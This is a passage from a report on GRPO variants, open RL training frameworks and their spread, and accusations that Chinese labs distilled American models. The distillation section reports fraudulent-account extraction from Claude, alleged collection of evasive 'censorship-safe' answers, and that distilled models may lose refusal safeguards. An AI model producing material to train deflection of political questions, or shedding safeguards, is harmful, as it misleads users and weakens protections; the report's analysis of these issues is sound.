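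| Version | AIME 2024 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Also raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Also penalize long answers gradually | 41 |
| Also weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Also skip questions without a learning signal | 50 |

#### DAPO's four repairs

The higher clipping limit is meant to stop the model from settling too early on a few ways of answering. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 in one batch, but one with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012, so unusual but useful words are slow to become common. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower limit would have let the model drop words entirely. This raises the rare token's ceiling only to 0.0128, but the difference accumulates over many batches. DeepSeek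 had dealt with the same problem more drastically, setting $\epsilon$ to 10 according to the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*, so a token could become eleven times as likely before clipping applied.

Dynamic sampling deals with groups in which all scores are equal. As a model improves, it answers more questions correctly every time, so it learns from fewer questions in each batch. The team therefore kept drawing questions until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that the extra sampling requires more computation. The DAPO team found that its model still reached the same score sooner, partly because a few very long answers take up most of the generation time.

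Weighting tokens equally corrects a side effect of the $1/|y_i|$ in GRPO's formula. That factor makes every answer count equally, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. As a result, the model learns too little from good long solutions, and training barely penalizes long stretches of repetition or gibberish. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. This added only one point to the score but controlled the length of answers better.

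DAPO's remaining fix changes the penalty for answers that exceed the length limit. Software normally cuts these answers off and marks them wrong, even if their reasoning was sound. DAPO instead applies a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to a full point at 20,480, so an answer with 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

The team also dropped the KL penalty, because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Without the penalty, and with an automatic check supplying the reward, only the model being trained has to stay in memory. Dropping the penalty would be riskier with a reward model, which the language model could then exploit further.

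DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's model, but the step count doesn't include the answers that dynamic sampling discards. The scores in the table also depend on the order in which the team added the changes, and all come from one mathematics competition. DAPO's more lasting contribution may be the code and 17,000 training problems the team released, neither of which DeepSeek had provided for R1.

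#### Dr. GRPO

Sea AI Lab in Singapore published Dr. GRPO in the same month, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Dr. GRPO removes both of GRPO's divisions, by the answer's length and by the standard deviation.

Dividing by length reduces the per-token penalty for long wrong answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is penalised 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers, which suggests that some of the growth in answer length that people took for deeper reasoning was an artefact of the formula.

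Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If one of 16 answers is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, and if eight are right it is 0.5, so dividing scales up the advantages about twice as much in the first case. Without the division, the example with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. DAPO corrects the length problem in a different way and keeps the division.

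#### CISPO

MiniMax introduced CISPO with its reasoning model M1 in June 2025 to address another effect of clipping. Once a token's ratio passes the limit, PPO and GRPO ignore that token for the remaining updates on the batch. MiniMax found that this happened to words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark when a model reconsiders its approach. These words were rare at first, so the first update raised their probabilities enough to push their ratios past the limit.

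CISPO caps the ratio but keeps the token in the update. If a token with a positive advantage rises in probability from 0.01 to 0.03, its ratio is 3. That is over the limit, so GRPO stops pushing the probability up on that batch. CISPO keeps pushing it up, with a weight equal to the cap.

#### GSPO

Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO in July 2025. GRPO scores whole answers but calculates a separate ratio for every token, and each ratio is a noisy estimate from a single sample. The noise builds up over long answers and can make training collapse. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. An update to such a model can change which parameters a token uses and so abruptly shift the token's probability.

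GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole answer:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 1.5 and 0.8, GSPO's ratio for the answer is the square root of their product, about 1.10. Clipping then keeps or drops the entire answer. GRPO compares each token's ratio with the limits separately, so the token with a ratio of 1.5 would exceed the usual upper limit.

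All four corrections keep DeepSeek's central idea, the comparison within a group. Three came from mainland Chinese companies, with university partners in DAPO's case, and one came from Singapore, so much of the published work on this algorithm in 2025 was done in Asia. Researchers are still adapting DAPO in 2026. *Learning from Hard Prompts* modifies its dynamic sampling to learn more from difficult questions, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* applies it, without dynamic sampling, to models that interpret very short television dramas.

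### Western models trained with GRPO

Meta was among the first large Western companies to report using GRPO. In February 2025, a month after R1, its SWE-RL project trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to repair software. The reward measured how closely the model's patch matched the human programmers' patch. A correct patch can differ from the human one, so this reward was less accurate than running tests, but it took little enough computation to use on a huge number of past repairs.

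The Allen Institute for AI used PPO for the last stage of Tülu 3 in late 2024, then switched to GRPO a few months later for an updated version, Tülu 3.1. Its Olmo 3 models, from November 2025, also use GRPO. Their version raises the upper clipping limit and drops the KL penalty, as DAPO does, and removes the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The American chip company NVIDIA used GRPO to improve scientific reasoning in Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the largest model in a family it built from Meta's Llama and released in spring 2025. Mistral AI trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with GRPO in June 2025, and also dropped the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit.

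These developers could adopt GRPO from a paper, since an engineer with working PPO code can implement it by deleting the value model and adding a few lines. They also adopted the Chinese and Singaporean corrections within months. They depended on DeepSeek less than this record might suggest, because GRPO is mostly PPO, and DeepSeek's own comparison shows that well-tuned PPO performs almost as well.

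All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI had concealed key details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have publicly named the reinforcement learning algorithms behind their flagship reasoning models. They may use GRPO, a related algorithm or something unpublished, so GRPO's known influence in the West is limited to open models and published research.

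## Who writes the software that runs this training?

Most engineers who train a model with GRPO install a training framework, the software that runs post-training across many processors, and select GRPO in a settings file instead of writing the algorithm themselves. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) compares seven open frameworks, five from Chinese institutions and two from Western ones. The Chinese frameworks use American software to distribute work, generate answers and update weights.

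### Writing and training on the same chips

At each step of PPO-based RLHF, the language model writes answers, the other three models evaluate them, and the software updates the language model and the value model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, so four of them take up 560. The weights alone fill seven NVIDIA A100 chips, which have at most 80 gigabytes each.

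Writing and training also put different demands on a chip. A model writes one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each one, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle much of the time. During training the answers already exist, so the chip can process all their tokens together. The best way to divide a model among chips therefore differs between the two phases. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The software might split the model into eight pieces for training, but writing can be faster with four copies, each split across two chips and working on different prompts.

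Switching between these layouts requires moving the weights at every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model with the two phases on separate chips, the transfer can take up to 36 percent of the time.

Early frameworks handled this poorly. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat put all four models on the same chips, which left too little memory to write many answers at once. When Hu and colleagues profiled a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, writing answers took about 80 percent of the training time. Hugging Face's TRL saved memory by merging the language model and the value model, but users then couldn't follow Fudan's recommendation to start the value model from the reward model.

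### OpenRLHF spreads the models out

OpenRLHF, which Hu and colleagues presented in May 2024, puts the models on different chips and combines three existing packages. Ray assigns the models to chips and coordinates them. vLLM, a package for serving chatbots to many users, generates the answers. DeepSpeed does the training and divides the weights, gradients and optimizer records among the chips. After each update, OpenRLHF copies the new weights from DeepSpeed to vLLM. In the test with 70 billion parameters, 16 of the 32 chips only generated answers, and each of the four models had four of the remaining chips.

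Hu and colleagues timed one round of PPO on 1,024 prompts with NVIDIA A800 chips:

| Llama 2 model | Chips | DeepSpeed-Chat (seconds) | OpenRLHF (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | 855 | 471 | 1.8 |
| 13 billion | 32 | 1,529 | 609 | 2.5 |
| 34 billion | 32 | 3,635 | 1,526 | 2.4 |
| 70 billion | 32 | 10,407 | 4,489 | 2.3 |

The comparison is fairer than many of its kind, because they tuned DeepSpeed-Chat first and fixed some of its bugs. They attribute the time saved to vLLM's faster text generation and Ray's placement of the models. The breakdown of the times suggests that how much each contributes depends on model size. Faster generation accounts for 85 percent of the saving at 7 billion parameters but only about a fifth at 70 billion. Most of the rest came from faster answer evaluation, training and weight transfer, which all sped up once the models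 no longer shared chips.

OpenRLHF also includes several of the fixes that Fudan researchers found by experiment in 2023, such as reward normalization and a warm-up for the value model. New users get these fixes when they install the software, so they don't have to discover them through failed training runs.

### veRL rearranges a single copy

Sheng and colleagues, seven of them at ByteDance and two at the University of Hong Kong, published the HybridFlow paper in September 2024 and released the software as veRL. They argued that OpenRLHF's layout leaves chips idle while one phase waits for another, and that it needs two copies of the language model, one for generating text and one for training. veRL can keep a single copy and rearrange it between phases.

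Suppose training needs a quarter of the model on each of four chips, and writing text needs half of it on each. An obvious layout for writing gives the first half to chips 1 and 3 and the second half to chips 2 and 4. Chip 2 then holds the second quarter for training and the third and fourth quarters for writing. Those parts don't overlap, so the chip needs extra memory. veRL instead gives the first half to chips 1 and 2 and the second half to chips 3 and 4. Every chip already holds half of what it needs and fetches only one more quarter. In the tests, veRL's design cut the time spent switching between training and writing by 55 percent on average, and by up to 89 percent for 70-billion-parameter models.

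veRL also searches for the best placement of the models. There are 15 ways to group four models on shared or separate chips, and a program estimates how fast each would run on the available cluster. With 16 to 64 chips, it was fastest to put all four models on the same ones. On 128 chips, a 13-billion-parameter model trained fastest with 64 chips for the language model, 32 for the value model and 16 each for the other two, which is OpenRLHF's approach.

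Alignment researchers probably benefit most from veRL's separation of the algorithm from the machinery that runs it. A central program sets the order of the steps, while the chips assigned to each model handle their own calculations. A researcher can therefore write PPO in eight lines. Sheng and colleagues show that five more lines turn it into Safe RLHF, the Peking University method with a separate cost model for harm. A researcher who defined harm differently could use the same five lines with different labels.

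#### The reported speed-ups

Sheng and colleagues tested veRL on up to 128 A100 chips, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. With PPO, it processed more tokens per second than three other frameworks:

| Compared with | Average speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat (Microsoft) | 3.67 | 7.84 |
| OpenRLHF | 3.25 | 5.93 |
| NeMo-Aligner (NVIDIA) | 12.52 | 20.57 |

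The figure for NeMo-Aligner is weak evidence about veRL's design because NVIDIA's software lacked a key-value cache, a standard feature that stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The lead over OpenRLHF shrinks to 1.68 times on large clusters, for a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 chips. Sheng and colleagues also forced every answer to be 1,024 tokens long, so the test didn't measure how well veRL copes when a few very long answers hold up a whole batch, as can happen in real training. Both sets of speed-ups come from developers testing their own software against 2024 versions of its rivals.

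ByteDance soon used veRL for more than preference training. The paper had noted that an answer-checking program could replace the reward model, and six months later the *DAPO* team built its reasoning system on veRL.

#### The same engineers

The Chinese frameworks share people as well as ideas. Three of OpenRLHF's seven authors are also credited on papers or software for rival frameworks. Xibin Wu of ByteDance co-wrote the HybridFlow paper. Zilin Zhu, then at Tencent, is the first author of slime, and Weixun Wang, then at NetEase, is the first author of the paper on Alibaba's ROLL. Experience with one framework could therefore pass to the next without being published.

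### The American layers underneath

OpenRLHF and veRL are thin layers on top of other people's work. In 2024 veRL consisted of about 12,000 lines of Python, and most of the heavy computation happened in packages from American universities and companies:

| Task | Package | Origin | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating chips | Ray | University of California, Berkeley | OpenRLHF, veRL |
| Writing answers | vLLM | University of California, Berkeley | OpenRLHF, veRL |
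| Training | DeepSpeed | Microsoft | OpenRLHF, veRL |
| Training | Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | veRL |
| Training | PyTorch FSDP | Meta | veRL |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | NVIDIA | OpenRLHF, veRL |

OpenRLHF is also designed to work with Hugging Face's library for loading models and datasets. Both teams ran their tests on NVIDIA chips.

In this software, Chinese developers depend heavily on American engineering but hardly at all on alignment research. Developers use Ray, vLLM and the training packages for many kinds of AI work, and a rule against publishing alignment methods would leave all of them available. The code is open, so if the American developers stopped releasing updates, Chinese developers could keep using and changing the versions they have. veRL supports three training packages, so losing any one of them would be less serious.

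#### When two packages disagree

Separate packages for writing and training calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights and text. This is a problem because PPO and GRPO divide a token's new probability by its old one to measure how far the model has moved. If the writing package gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training package gives it 0.11, the ratio is 1.1 before training has changed anything.

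Developers usually avoid this by having the training package recalculate the probabilities of every answer, which takes extra computation. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that their algorithm, GSPO, could skip this step because it uses the probability of a whole answer and so tolerates small errors on single tokens. They argue this from the formula and do not test it. Truncated importance sampling, masked importance sampling and rollout routing replay, which are now common in the frameworks, also deal with the mismatch.

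### How a paper becomes a setting

Pan, at the University of Melbourne, measured how often a published method reaches this software. Pan chose seven frameworks because they are developed in public, run their own training loop with several algorithms, and have at least 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Pan traced their code history up to September or October 2026.

The other side of the comparison consists of 6,939 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 whose title or abstract mentions both language models and reinforcement learning. Pan labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and classed 1,598 as proposing a general training method rather than one for a particular task. When Pan checked 200 papers by hand, the labels were right about this distinction for 188.

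Only 37 of the 1,598 methods, or 2.3 percent, had reached the main version of at least one framework. Between five and seven methods per quarter were added within 180 days of publication, even as the number of new methods rose from 72 to 386 per quarter.

GSPO was among the methods that frameworks adopted fastest. Hugging Face's TRL added it three days after Alibaba's paper appeared, before Alibaba's own framework, ROLL, did. veRL, OpenRLHF, ROLL and slime added it within a week of the paper, and all seven frameworks now include it. Only two of the 43 other general methods published that month have been added to any of the seven.

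The median delay for the recent methods that frameworks adopted was about 30 days. GRPO took much longer, even though TRL had existed since 2020. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, but it first appeared in one of the seven frameworks in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. As with RLHF in China before ChatGPT, the paper was available for months before a successful product made other developers want the method.

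#### What helps a method get in

Among papers from 2025, 41 percent of those with an included method had trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10 percent of a random sample of the others. Small changes to an existing formula made up 29 percent of the included methods and 9 percent of those in the sample. Publishing code made no visible difference, since 44 percent of the papers in each group had done so.

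A cautious researcher who withholds code may not stop others from using a method. Shevlane and Dafoe treat code and insights as separate things to release, but for changes this small the insight may be enough, because framework developers can write the few lines themselves. Thirteen methods appear in at least three frameworks each, for a total of 70 additions. The paper's own authors contributed the code for only six of these, and other named people contributed it for 40. For the remaining 24, Pan could not identify the contributor or compare the names.

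Developers declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods the frameworks left out. About 95 percent of the omitted methods never came up in the frameworks' public discussions.

Pan's report is a first version by a single author, so other researchers may still correct the counts. It also records what the software offers, not what people run, and a framework can include a setting for years without anyone using it.

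### Five Chinese frameworks and two Western ones

Pan does not sort the frameworks or methods by country. The table below takes the builders of veRL and OpenRLHF from the first pages of their papers, and the other builders from the organizations behind the projects. GitHub stars are bookmarks that users give a project, and were counted on 19 October 2026. The last column shows how many of the 13 widely included methods each framework offers.

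| Framework | Builders | Stars | Widely included methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| veRL | ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, China | 23,926 | 13 |
| TRL | Hugging Face, United States and France | 19,551 | 10 |
| OpenRLHF | open-source team with members at four Chinese companies | 10,097 | 8 |
| slime | Tsinghua University, China | 8,686 | 9 |
| AReaL | Ant Group and Tsinghua University, China | 5,843 | 10 |
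| ROLL | Alibaba, China | 3,430 | 9 |
| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA, United States | 2,074 | 11 |

The five Chinese frameworks have about 52,000 stars together, and the two Western ones have about 22,000. These counts understate how widely TRL is used, because other popular tools use it internally. Unsloth, for example, a general fine-tuning tool with 78,250 stars, builds its reinforcement learning on TRL. The selection leaves out four frameworks that met Pan's criteria, including one from the Allen Institute for AI, but they would have added only two methods to the 37.

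### Where the 13 methods come from

The same rule of classifying work by institution gives this result for the methods:

| Method | Institutions | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping limit (DAPO) | ByteDance, Tsinghua, University of Hong Kong | 7 |
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | ByteDance, Tsinghua, University of Hong Kong | 6 |
| Equal weight for all tokens (DAPO) | ByteDance, Tsinghua, University of Hong Kong | 5 |
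| Treatment of overlong answers (DAPO) | ByteDance, Tsinghua, University of Hong Kong | 5 |
| GSPO | Alibaba | 7 |
| CISPO | MiniMax | 6 |
| Masked importance sampling | Ant Group | 6 |
| SAPO | Alibaba (probable) | 3 |
| Dr. GRPO | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | 6 |
| GDPO | NVIDIA (probable) | 3 |
| Truncated importance sampling | open | 6 |
| REINFORCE++ | open | 5 |
| Rollout routing replay | open | 5 |

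The papers' first pages show where GSPO and the four DAPO methods come from. MiniMax and Ant Group's Ling team signed their reports as organizations, though Pan notes that several groups published masked importance sampling at nearly the same time. The origins of SAPO and GDPO are probable, based on shared authors. Nine of SAPO's ten authors also wrote the GSPO paper, and most of GDPO's leading authors had written an earlier paper from NVIDIA. Dr. GRPO, described in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, comes from Singapore.

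Pan's catalogue lists authors but not employers for the three open methods. Jian Hu, who leads OpenRLHF, is the first author on REINFORCE++ and listed only "OpenRLHF Team" as his affiliation on the paper's first page, so that method has no clear country.

Chinese institutions therefore produced at least eight of the 13 methods, a majority even if all three unresolved cases are Western. The result is weaker when counted by paper, because DAPO supplied four of the methods. Of the ten sources, five are Chinese, one is Singaporean, one is American and three are unresolved.

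The count also starts in 2025, so it leaves out the earlier American work that these methods build on. Most of them adjust GRPO, which is a version of OpenAI's PPO. The table is good evidence of who has been improving the algorithms since R1, but it is no evidence of whether either side could have made its progress without the other.

Western frameworks have adopted the same work, so any preference Chinese maintainers have for papers from their own country can't explain the pattern. TRL and NeMo-RL each offer seven of the eight Chinese methods. Since August 2025, TRL has weighted all tokens equally by default, a rule that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua proposed in DAPO. In the other direction, veRL includes NVIDIA's GDPO.

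### Who uses whose framework?

There are fewer documented cases of whole frameworks crossing over than of methods. rLLM, a framework for training AI agents, began at Berkeley and runs its training through veRL. The American start-up RadixArk built its framework, miles, from a copy of slime. On the Chinese side, Alibaba's ModelScope team built the reinforcement learning in its fine-tuning tool, ms-swift, on TRL.

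This evidence excludes the closed laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because outsiders cannot inspect their training code. Even for open models, developers usually train the largest ones with in-house systems or a framework from their own region. In 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, Pan found no Western developer that named a Chinese framework, or the reverse.

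## How much passes through model outputs and weights?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their training code private but sell access to their models, so a customer can train another model on the answers. American companies and security agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. Answers and weights also leave China. The American start-up Thinking Machines used answers from a Chinese model to begin post-training its first model, and Japanese companies have built models on Alibaba's weights.

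### What a model's answers can carry

Distillation in the narrow technical sense trains a student model on its teacher's full probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.06 and all other words 0.04. A student trained on these numbers learns from all of them at once. Companies that sell access to a model don't show customers its full probabilities, as Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on his site Interconnects. A customer sees only the word the teacher picked, and would need hundreds of samples to estimate the probabilities. Anyone who runs a model with open weights can read them directly.

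A student model can still learn a good deal from another model's answers alone. It picks up style easily, as Hugging Face found when Zephyr began its replies with stock phrases from GPT-3.5's dialogues. Reasoning steps are also valuable because they show the student the method as well as the result. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

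A student model learns to refuse as its teacher does only if the developer trains it on the teacher's refusals. A developer who asks the teacher only for computer code gets no examples of how to decline a request for a nerve agent, and one who does collect refusals can delete them before training. Anthropic warned in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Test scores that Thinking Machines published in July 2026 are consistent with this warning but don't prove it. On FORTRESS, which tests whether a model refuses requests about weapons and violence, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0 percent and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1, while Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 65.2, so a model can have weak safeguards for other reasons.

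A teacher model can also grade the student's answers, as GPT-4 graded other models' answers for UltraFeedback. Grades suit reinforcement learning better than the teacher's own answers do, because the student trains on its own answers and the grades serve as the reward.

The teacher's answers cannot replace that practice, because PPO and GRPO train on answers that the student itself has just written. The teacher's answers also don't contain its algorithms or training software. Even plain imitation can make the student worse, which Lambert says researchers have often seen with particular teachers.

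A company that stopped publishing alignment research would therefore still pass on some of its model's behavior to anyone who could obtain the model's answers, but not the ability to train the model that way.

### The accusations

OpenAI began privately raising concerns shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorization, according to the Bloomberg story in NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*.

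On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American laboratories. OpenAI also wrote that distillation, mostly tied to China and occasionally to Russia, had continued despite the company's attempts to stop it.

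Anthropic published its accusation on 23 February. It counted over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grades for use as rewards, "censorship-safe" material on political subjects |
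| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

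The dispute widened in the spring. Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in written testimony that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum on what it called adversarial distillation. Anthropic wrote a letter about Alibaba in June, and in September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

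The agencies say DeepSeek wanted distilled data for reasoning and specialized skills such as legal work and creative writing, and Alibaba wanted it to improve software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation. They say Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the distilled data would have cost.

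The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The claim can be true only of later versions of DeepSeek's models, and even then the distillation would have happened after the period the agencies give.

### Answers fit for a censor

In its accusation against DeepSeek, Anthropic alleges the most direct link yet between an American model and Chinese censorship. It says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic believes DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, and says it traced the accounts involved to specific researchers at the company.

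If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek used Claude, a model Anthropic had trained to be helpful, to produce training material for political censorship. This would be a more direct contribution than a published method, because Claude would have written the material itself. DeepSeek could then have used it in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, for example by pairing a question about a jailed dissident with a polite reply on another subject.

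There is little public evidence for this claim. Anthropic gives no sample of these prompts and doesn't count them separately. Its figure of 150,000 covers everything DeepSeek asked for. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whether Claude rewrote the questions or wrote evasive answers to them.

Rewritten questions would instead help teach a model not to refuse harmless requests. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) summarizes the standard that Chinese regulators published in February 2024. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one test and no more than 5 percent in another. To pass the second test, a developer needs to train the model on harmless questions that sound sensitive. Both the rewritten questions and the evasive answers would help DeepSeek comply with the content rules, but only the answers would teach a model to evade.

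Lambert considers the effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible because 150,000 exchanges are very few for training a language model. That is a good argument about general ability but a weaker one about a narrow habit. OpenAI used fewer than 15,000 examples to teach InstructGPT to answer prompts, so a tenth of DeepSeek's exchanges might have been enough to teach a model to deflect questions about a few dozen subjects.

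DeepSeek probably did not need Claude for this, though. Ito and Takaguchi asked an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 300 politically sensitive questions, and it refused or hedged on 65.7 percent of them. DeepSeek also had V3, which judged the answer pairs for R1's reward model and could presumably have written evasive replies too. Using Claude may have saved time or improved the wording. If Western laboratories had published no alignment papers, DeepSeek could still have asked Claude for the same material, and only Anthropic's control over who uses Claude, and for what, could have prevented it.

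### What DeepSeek and others reply

DeepSeek made its main statements when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, before the accusations of 2026. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had taken in AI-generated text from the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a fuller statement, in which DeepSeek said that it used only web pages and e-books for the base model, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

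Huan Sun of Ohio State University said the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had led the Zephyr work and refereed the R1 paper, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate R1 had persuaded him that the recipe probably works without them.

R1-Zero, which had no teacher model's solutions to imitate, supports his view. The evidence is imperfect because the base model had already been trained on some ChatGPT answers from the web. DeepSeek's denial, as reported, covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. It does not cover grades from Claude or the V3 fine-tuning data on writing and other general tasks that DeepSeek reused to train R1.

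Chinese commentators have responded more to the political argument than to the technical one. A commentary from Fudan University describes the White House memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls. It attributes the campaign to American unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

#### How much difference it makes

Lambert takes Moonshot's and MiniMax's use of Claude more seriously than DeepSeek's. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the two companies' total at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert says ten times as much would be reasonable, so the alleged collection could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. A little data from the best model can bring large gains in a skill that a laboratory has not yet learned to train.

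He still doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training. Working out which answers help and how to mix them with other data is research in itself. The laboratories also have to run their own reinforcement learning, and their open publications show that they do this well. He thinks they buy answers largely because they are short of chips, and buying answers saves them from having to generate their own. American laboratories also use a lot of synthetic data. His own team used millions of hours of chip time to produce it for Olmo 3.

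A developer cut off from American models could make the first training examples in other ways. It could sample many answers from its own model and keep the correct ones, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's solutions, or pay Chinese experts to write examples. Both would probably cost more or take longer than copying from Claude, but the companies probably would not be stuck without distillation.

Others give distillation more weight. According to an analysis in Just Security, the apparent efficiency of Chinese developers "did not rest on engineering alone", and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) presents distillation as a way around American limits on chip exports. Both rely on disclosures by OpenAI and other American companies, so they don't add independent evidence of how much distillation helped.

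The accusers also have interests at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese companies whose models often cost users little or nothing. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. The security agencies work for a government engaged in that competition. The companies' records may well show who sent the requests, but outsiders can't inspect them, and nobody can tell from a log of requests how much the distillation improved a model.

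Researchers could measure that more directly by training two copies of the same base model, one starting from a rival's answers and the other from examples its developer had produced alone, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. The extra time the second copy needed to catch up would measure the benefit. A small version of this experiment could use open models. An effective block on access would provide another test, because companies that depend on distillation should then fall behind.

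### From Kimi to Inkling

Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released its first foundation model, Inkling, in July 2026. It trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on answers from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also noted this use of Chinese data.

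The company says this step took a small fraction of the computing power for post-training and that most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Lambert expects distilled data to have a similar role in China. The step could still have a substantial effect, because the first examples determine how well the model can attempt the tasks when reinforcement learning begins.

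Moonshot gives away Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could openly use Kimi to produce answers for training Inkling. The alleged use of Claude is different, because Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's outputs and does not sell access in China. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's answers, some of GPT-4o's traits may have returned to an American model, Inkling, through K2's successor.

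Thinking Machines separately trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that may be censored. The American company Cognition then tested the model for propaganda and censorship, and Thinking Machines reports that it strongly resisted censorship. This is good evidence that a developer can start with Chinese model outputs and still produce a politically frank model. Cognition tested Inkling after both training steps, so the test does not show whether Kimi's answers had initially made it more cautious.

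### Chinese politics in Japanese models

A model built from another model's weights can inherit its political training without the developers choosing to. Ito, an economist at the University of Tokyo, and Takaguchi, a journalist and visiting professor at Chiba University, found 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built from Qwen or DeepSeek models by the end of July 2025. Companies favoured Qwen because it handled Japanese well and had a permissive licence. They typically trained it further to predict the next word in Japanese text, then fine-tuned it.

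Ito and Takaguchi tested four of these derivatives, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. They asked the models 300 questions from a test set that Fudan University and a Chinese standards institute had published in August 2024. The questions dealt with overthrowing the state or the socialist system, harming national security or the country's image, and splitting the nation. A program searched the answers for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot answer", and hedges, such as "As an AI language model".

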